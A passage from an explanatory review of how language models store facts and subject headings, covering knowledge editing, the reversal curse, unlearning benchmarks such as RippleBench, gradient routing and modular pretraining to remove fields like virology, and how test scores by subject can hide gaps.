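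Huang and colleagues also found that five editing methods changed about 65 per cent of the facts in GPT-J that should have stayed the same. The damage was greater when those facts' vectors were close to the edited fact's vector in the layer being edited, and when they lay in a crowded region. This is a correlation, but it suggests that edits spread more by closeness of vectors than by logical connection. That also matters for how damage spreads after unlearning. Closeness helped wanted changes only up to a point. Edits reached related facts less often when the facts had very similar vectors but needed different new answers.

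### From B back to A

In a knowledge graph, we can usually follow a link from either end. If a database records that Robert Peel was the prime minister who repealed the Corn Laws, we can use it to look up either what Peel repealed or who repealed the Corn Laws. Berglund and colleagues (2023) reported that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they named the reversal curse. A model that had seen this fact only in sentences with Peel's name first might complete those sentences correctly but fail to name him when asked who repealed the Corn Laws.

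This is evidence against the view that models store facts as links they can follow in both directions. It fits the account of recall in which the model retrieves attributes from the hidden state at the subject's name. Training on "Peel repealed the Corn Laws" trains the model to predict what follows "Peel", but not to predict "Peel" after "Corn Laws". Similarly, when Niu and colleagues edited a model's stored fact about the capital of Canada, the change didn't carry over to the reversed statement.

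The curse is compatible with models storing facts in some kind of graph. The links could work in one direction, much as a telephone directory makes it easy to find a number from a name but hard to find a name from a number. A model could also hold a second link for the reverse wherever the training text states the fact both ways, as it usually does for common facts. The model may then answer questions in both directions without being able to derive one fact from the other.

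Is-a links are also harder to test fairly in reverse. "A labrador is a kind of" has few good endings, while "One kind of dog is a" has hundreds, so a model isn't wrong if it completes the second with something other than "labrador". Powell and colleagues wrote reversed questions but relied mainly on forward ones, because the editing methods were designed for those. Family relations make a cleaner test. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's, and RippleEdits includes this under logical generalisation.

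The results on that test suggest that the difficulty is mainly in retrieving facts from the weights. Llama 7B did much better when the new fact was in the prompt, where attention can reach both names at once. The difficulty remains with later editing methods. The three in *SUIT*'s test of single edits scored only 19 to 26 per cent in the category that includes reversal. That category also includes other inferences, such as working out a person's mother from a sibling's mother, so the scores don't measure reversal alone.

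### Having a hierarchy and using it

A model may also have the is-a link but fail to pass a property down because it doesn't apply the link. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this distinction in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, where they compared seven language models with versions further trained on images and text.

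For their main test, they converted labelled pictures into written descriptions, such as one of a dog on a yellow surfboard, and asked about the objects under broader names, such as whether the scene contains any mammals. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four versions of the question about unrelated categories. In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better on this text-only test.

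Three checks counted against the obvious explanation, that the versions trained on images had learned a better taxonomy. In most pairs, both models did about equally well when asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle. The team also compared the models' unembeddings in the coordinates that Park and colleagues recommend. The similarities between concepts were almost the same before and after image training (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), and both versions matched WordNet about equally (0.38 to 0.43). Finally, the input vectors of categories and their members were no closer in the versions trained on images.

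The differences appeared when the models processed a question. In one pair based on Qwen2.5, the team compared the hidden state at "dog" in the description with the one at "mammal" in the question. The closer the two states were, relative to unrelated categories, the more likely the model was to answer correctly, and this relationship was generally stronger in the version trained on images. That version's hidden states at the end of the question also separated true category pairs from false ones more clearly. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training improved the use of taxonomic knowledge without changing the knowledge itself much, though they note that their evidence is not causal.

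It is also unclear how much of the gain came from images. The versions trained on them may have practised on the picture questions from which the team built its test. Most performed close to chance without the scene descriptions, so they hadn't memorised the answers, but they could still have become better at that kind of question. One result does suggest that images helped. The version of Qwen2.5 trained on them did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. This pattern was weaker and not statistically significant in the text-only version.

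## What goes wrong when a subject heading is treated as a part of the model

Suppose a developer wants to release a language model with little knowledge of virology. The developer collects virology texts, trains the model to do badly on them, and checks that it fails a virology exam. Researchers call this unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. The developer uses the label "virology" both to choose the texts and to describe what the model should have lost.

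### How far the damage spreads

Most tests of unlearning combine questions on the target with a broad exam such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured what happens to the topics in between. For a topic c, they define the change as

Δ(c) = accuracy on c before unlearning − accuracy on c afterwards

The ripple curve gives the average change at each distance x from the target:

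ripple(x) = average of Δ(c) over all topics c at distance x

If unlearning removed one topic and nothing else, the curve would be high at distance zero and fall to zero straight after it.

The team started from the biology part of WMDP, a widely used test of knowledge that people could misuse. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reduced the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in that part to 584 topics. A search program then ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic by turning each article into a vector and comparing the vectors by their cosine. Claude wrote five questions about each article, for a total of 352,961 different questions. The table illustrates the ranking for one topic, the influenza B virus.

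| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza, influenza A virus |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 250 to 500 | Immunoglobulin E, herd immunity |
| Above 500 | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

Immunoglobulin E is the antibody behind many allergies, so allergies are moderately distant from this topic. People asked which of two articles was closer to a topic agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time when one article was very close and the other distant. When both were distant, agreement fell to chance.

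Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight lowered accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. The recovery was smooth for ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the field. GradDiff and TAR left large losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models with MMLU had shown only minimal harm. A broad exam contains few questions close to any one target, so a loss concentrated there barely changes the average score.

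Rinberg and colleagues also tested models from three other families, using ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and a method called RMU on Zephyr. The curves were nearly identical to Llama's, and the team concludes that the ripple curve depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. The curves could also be similar because the models learned similar neighbourhoods of topics from similar training text.

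The far end of the curve is hard to interpret because the methods removed all of WMDP's biology at once, while the team measured distance from each of the 584 topics separately. Each question therefore appears at about eight distances on average. An article that ranks 600th for influenza may rank fifth for another removed topic, and its loss then counts at both distances. Some of the damage recorded far from one removed topic may therefore be close to another. Counting each question only at its shortest distance would fix this. The team mentioned that option but kept every distance for simplicity.

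### When the topic survives

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on Claude's questions about the nearest articles, or even on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues think current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. Removal by heading can therefore harm knowledge outside the heading and still leave knowledge under it in place. The developer in the opening example might end up with a model that does worse on allergies and still answers many questions about viruses.

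The size of this gap is uncertain, though. Claude's questions ask about whatever the Wikipedia article covers rather than rewording the original questions, so a model could lose the specialist facts in WMDP and keep the encyclopaedic ones. Claude also put the right answer at B or C in 82 per cent of its questions. A model that had forgotten everything and always chose C would score 44 per cent on them, instead of the 25 per cent expected if the answers were evenly spread. This bias cancels out, as the team points out, when one compares the same questions before and after unlearning, but not when one compares Claude's questions with WMDP's.

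The team also had people answer samples of Claude's questions and found that difficulty did not change with distance. But this check did not include WMDP's questions, and the gap is between the two sets. Testing several rewordings of each original question, all about the same fact, would show whether the model had lost the fact or only the ability to answer a particular wording.

### Separating the heading from similarity

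Topics under one heading usually have similar texts, so damage that weakens as texts become less similar will appear to follow the heading. To tell these patterns apart, researchers need cases in which the two would differ. Suppose they remove a model's knowledge of how influenza viruses copy themselves, which is a biology topic. The 1918 influenza pandemic belongs under history, but articles about it share much of their vocabulary with articles about the virus. The reproduction of ferns belongs under biology, but articles about it share very little. The three views of the tree predict different patterns of damage in this case.

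| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models hold a human-like tree that includes subject headings | Ferns suffer more than the pandemic |
| The tree shape comes from word statistics | The pandemic suffers more, and the heading makes no difference between equally similar topics |
| Headings are only labels | The heading makes no difference, and the damage may follow question format or shared names as well as similarity |

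Someone who holds the first view could reply that the model's tree contains only is-a links. The damage should then reach other viruses, because they are the same kind of thing, but the view implies nothing about ferns.

One pair of topics proves little, since the model may know one of them better to begin with. With many topics, a researcher could fit

damage = a + b × similarity + c × same heading

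where "same heading" is 1 for topics that share the target's heading and 0 for the rest. If c is clearly above zero, the heading matters even between topics of equal similarity. If c is close to zero while b is large, the developer should plan for damage to similar topics, whatever their subject.

The experiment should use topics on which the model is about equally accurate before unlearning, and its questions should all have the same format. The texts used for unlearning should not all be scientific papers, or the damage might follow academic style rather than subject. Because classifications differ, the researcher should repeat the fit with more than one. The experiment should also include several unlearning methods, because the eight in *RippleBench* spread damage so differently.

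Rinberg and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Their definition allows any measure of distance, including the number of links between two topics in a knowledge graph, but they used only text similarity. They also built a second set of questions on 100 topics in ten school subjects, including biology and history, but used it only to check their question-writing with people. Those questions would be a convenient starting point for the comparison.

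### Training a model to keep a field apart

Unlearning starts from a finished model and has to work with whatever arrangement training produced. Some researchers instead decide during training where a model will store a field. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each text, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the prediction error. Every text can then change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes. In its simplest form the rule is

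change in a weight = −(step size) × mask × gradient

with a mask of 1 where the text may change the weight and 0 where it may not. If texts on virology can change only certain neurons, the developer can delete those neurons afterwards and hope that the virology goes with them.

In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the updates for a single word, "California", to one coordinate of the hidden state in its middle layers. After training, the words whose unembedding vectors pointed most strongly along that coordinate included California, Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. A taxonomy of places would put Sacramento under California and Oregon at the same level as California, but the coordinate collected both, as one would expect if it gathered words that occur in similar sentences.

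Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region has features that help with the labelled text, the model also uses them on related unlabelled text, so it has less need to learn the same thing elsewhere. This makes the method attractive to developers who can't label everything.

They applied it to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. Deletion alone damaged more than virology, raising the model's prediction error, or loss, by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on general educational web pages. To repair the model, the team trained it briefly on general text, and then on two biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it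 on general text. This gap was almost the same when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the words themselves.

### Biology in Wikipedia

A later version of the method works on a whole subject heading. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They took their headings from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which has 64 topics, and gave each article the one with the highest score. Articles on biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three groups of articles differently:

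- Biology articles can change only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the team switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the team sets the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with two models that had never seen certain articles. For the first, a weak filter removed only biology. For the second, a strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, the team converted them into a compute penalty:

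penalty = 1 − (compute an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (compute spent on the full ordinary model)

A 95 per cent penalty on biology means that the model does only as well on biology as an ordinary model would after 5 per cent of the training. Any penalty on the other subjects is unwanted damage.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
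| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the models were trained on other articles in the time saved. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But 38 per cent is a large loss for subjects the team wanted to keep. Some loss is unavoidable, since even the weak filter harmed these subjects a little, presumably because biology articles also contain some medicine.

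The removal was also hard to reverse. When the team trained the models on biology again, the masked and strictly filtered models each needed 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's loss, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. When RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles hidden states on the target's texts, was applied after training instead, the model needed only 50 steps.

The masked model was poor at biology even before the reserved weights were removed, with a penalty of 85 per cent. A developer who wanted to give trusted users the full model would therefore have little ability in biology to offer them. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology articles change some of the shared weights, the penalty before removal fell to 30 per cent. After removal it was 88 per cent, so the separation was less complete. All these figures are for prediction error in a small model,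 and the team did not test whether it could still carry out biological tasks.

### One module for each field

By July 2026, the approach had been applied to larger models and to several fields at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small feed-forward module for each field to every layer. Text from a field always trains that field's module, but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users. In a model with 800 million parameters, they made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a field's module on, the model did about as well in that field as a model trained with the field's text, and with the module off, it did about as badly as a model trained without that text.

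One training run replaced the five that filtering would have needed. In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a field's data grew with model size, and the modular model's results stayed close to the filtered model's. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used routing in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to isolate unwanted behaviours rather than subjects.

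### Why a built-in part is not evidence of a natural one

If biology were already a natural part of language models, it should be easy to train a model that keeps biology separate. But success in training such a model doesn't show that biology is a natural part, because researchers have had similar success with categories nobody would expect a model to have as parts.

Researchers can build a compartment for deadlines into a model, though an ordinary model is unlikely to have one. Roland and colleagues also trained a small model on children's stories in 48 categories and made modules for four of them, chosen alphabetically, including "A Deadline or Time Limit". With that module off and another on, the model predicted deadline stories only as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. A model trained with those stories filtered out did as well as an ordinary model does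 after 65 per cent. Cloud and colleagues did much the same for any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. Shilov and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with "Military and Warfare" and got a pattern close to the one for biology.

A model that had never seen the deadline stories could still predict them fairly well, because other stories teach the same words, plots and grammar. Another model, however, lost 95 per cent on a similar measure when Wikipedia's biology articles were filtered out. The two results come from different models and texts, but they suggest that headings differ greatly in how much they contain that a model can't learn elsewhere. A developer can't judge this from a heading's name.

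Absorption, in which the reserved weights learn from related text without labels, is limited evidence that subjects are natural parts of a model. Shilov and colleagues measured it with stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the remaining weights had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. But this result may not hold for subjects, because Spanish and English use largely different words, and Chen and colleagues found that languages had much more distinct neurons than academic subjects did. Shilov and colleagues did not measure the same leakage for biology. Even low leakage there would not show that biology is a natural part of the model, because the researchers themselves created the region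 where it gathered.

The masked model did poorly on biology before removal, which if anything suggests the opposite, that a model learns the subject better when biology articles can change the weights it uses for everything else. But the reserved part was small, so the model may have lacked the capacity to learn more.

### Two models with the same score

Testing by subject seems safer than removal because it leaves the model unchanged, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from the score. Suppose two models take a biology test with 100 questions on each of five subtopics.

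| Model | Cell biology | Genetics | Ecology | Zoology | Botany | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Models A and B both score 80 per cent on a biology test, but A scores 80 per cent in every branch, while B gets every botany question wrong and everything else right. The overall score therefore describes only A well. A plant nursery that asked half its biology questions about botany would get 80 per cent correct answers from A but only 50 per cent from B. If the test had left out botany, B would have had a perfect score. We could ignore cases like B if models had a single store for biology that was uniformly good or bad, but nothing in the evidence on how models recall facts justifies ignoring them.

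Repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. If each new version has 100 questions per subtopic, B, the model with the gap, scores exactly 80 per cent every time, while A's score varies by a couple of points. Scoring each subtopic separately reveals the gap with only a few questions. The chance that A would get five botany questions wrong in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

This works only because the gap in B matches a heading. Suppose instead that B knows everything about common species and nothing about rare ones, and that a fifth of the questions in every subtopic concern rare species. B would then score 80 per cent in all five subtopics, just like A. The same could happen if B failed whenever a question had an unusual format, which Elhelo and colleagues give us reason to expect. A tester who sorts the results only by subject can't see such gaps, so it makes sense to also sort them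 by how common the thing asked about is, by relation and by question format.

### Predicting gaps from neighbouring facts

A knowledge graph offers another way to look for gaps. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model that knows a lot about one entity also knows a lot about the entities linked to it. ("Homophily" is the tendency of similar things to be connected.) They turned facts from five knowledge graphs into sentences and asked five models whether each was true. An entity's score K is the share of its facts that the model accepts. The homophily of an entity v is

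H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over its neighbours u

If a model accepts 80 per cent of the facts about France and 70 per cent of those about each of its neighbours in the graph, H is 0.9. Most entities had an H of around 0.8, and neighbours were more alike in the share of facts accepted than entities picked at random. In one part of a graph, the model accepted a high share of the facts about a cluster of countries and a low share of those about a cluster of players and events from football history.

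Part of this similarity is built into the measure, because the fact that links two neighbours counts towards both their scores. Suppose every entity has two facts, and the model accepts or rejects each fact at random with equal probability. Two neighbours have one fact in common, so only the other two facts can make their scores differ. Their scores differ by 0.25 on average, which gives a homophily of 0.75. The scores of two unrelated entities differ by 0.375 on average, which gives 0.625. Neighbours would therefore have higher homophily than unrelated entities even though the model's answers were random. The effect shrinks when entities have many facts. *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) uses the same two formulas, so it has the same problem.

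The sentences also came from databases of facts, so nearly all of them should be true. A model that answered "true" to everything would score 1 on every entity and so have perfect homophily. Including false sentences would prevent this.

A second experiment is more useful for testing, because it measures whether neighbours help to find facts the model doesn't know. Sahu and colleagues chose 4,000 facts from each graph and checked a fifth of them with the model. They used the results to predict which of the remaining facts the model would reject, and picked those. One predictor used only a description of each entity, while the other, a graph neural network, also used descriptions of neighbouring entities. The table gives averages over two models and five graphs.

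| How the team chose the facts | Facts unknown to the model | Held-out facts accepted after training on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| From descriptions | 57.4% | 65.6% |
| From descriptions and neighbours | 61.2% | 67.7% |

Neighbours helped by only about 4 percentage points over descriptions alone, and in one of the ten combinations descriptions alone did better. The last column is harder to interpret. Before the extra training, the models accepted 49.9 per cent of the held-out facts, which were about entities absent from the training facts. Training on randomly chosen facts about other entities shouldn't teach a model much about these, yet acceptance rose by more than 10 points. The models may have become more likely to answer "true".

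Sahu and colleagues never compared the graph with subject headings, so we can't tell from their study which better predicts the gaps in a model's knowledge. The contrast between countries and football history may also come from how much people write about each. The study is still of modest use to testers, who could follow a model's failure on one entity with questions about the entities linked to it before moving on to the next subject.

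### Where a label is enough

Whether a subject heading needs a counterpart in the model depends on what people do with it.

| Use | What the heading has to do | Does it need a counterpart in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a sample of test questions | Cover the range of questions people will ask | No |
| Searching a collection of texts or features | Help people find what they want | No |
| Reporting results | Tell readers what the test contained | No |
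| Removing a field | Mark off knowledge that the model can lose without losing the rest | Yes |
| Editing a field with one change | Pass the change on to everything under it | Yes |
| Claiming that a model lacks a field | Ensure that failure on some questions means failure on the others | Yes |

For the first three, a poor heading makes the work less efficient or the report less clear, but people can see the problem and choose a better one. A report on model B, for example, needs only an extra line for botany. A mistake in removal can go unnoticed, because the test that should reveal it often uses the same heading. Researchers can partly avoid this by building the separation into the model during training, but they then have to label the texts and accept some loss in neighbouring fields.

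Editing a model by subject is harder still. When an edit changes an animal's category, the animal's properties often don't change to match, and the facts under a subject heading have no shared properties to change in the first place. A developer who wants to update what a model stores about economics therefore has to list the facts that should change.

Claims that a model knows nothing about a subject need the most evidence. Suppose a developer draws 300 questions at random from a list of virology questions, asks them without multiple-choice options, and the model answers none correctly. If it could answer 1 per cent of the list, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the true share is probably below 1 per cent. On a list as long as the one in *RippleBench*, that could still be 3,500 questions, and they could all concern the same virus. The calculation also covers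 only questions on the list, in the wording the developer used. To extend it to virology as a whole, the developer would have to show that the model's knowledge of the field is either all present or all absent.
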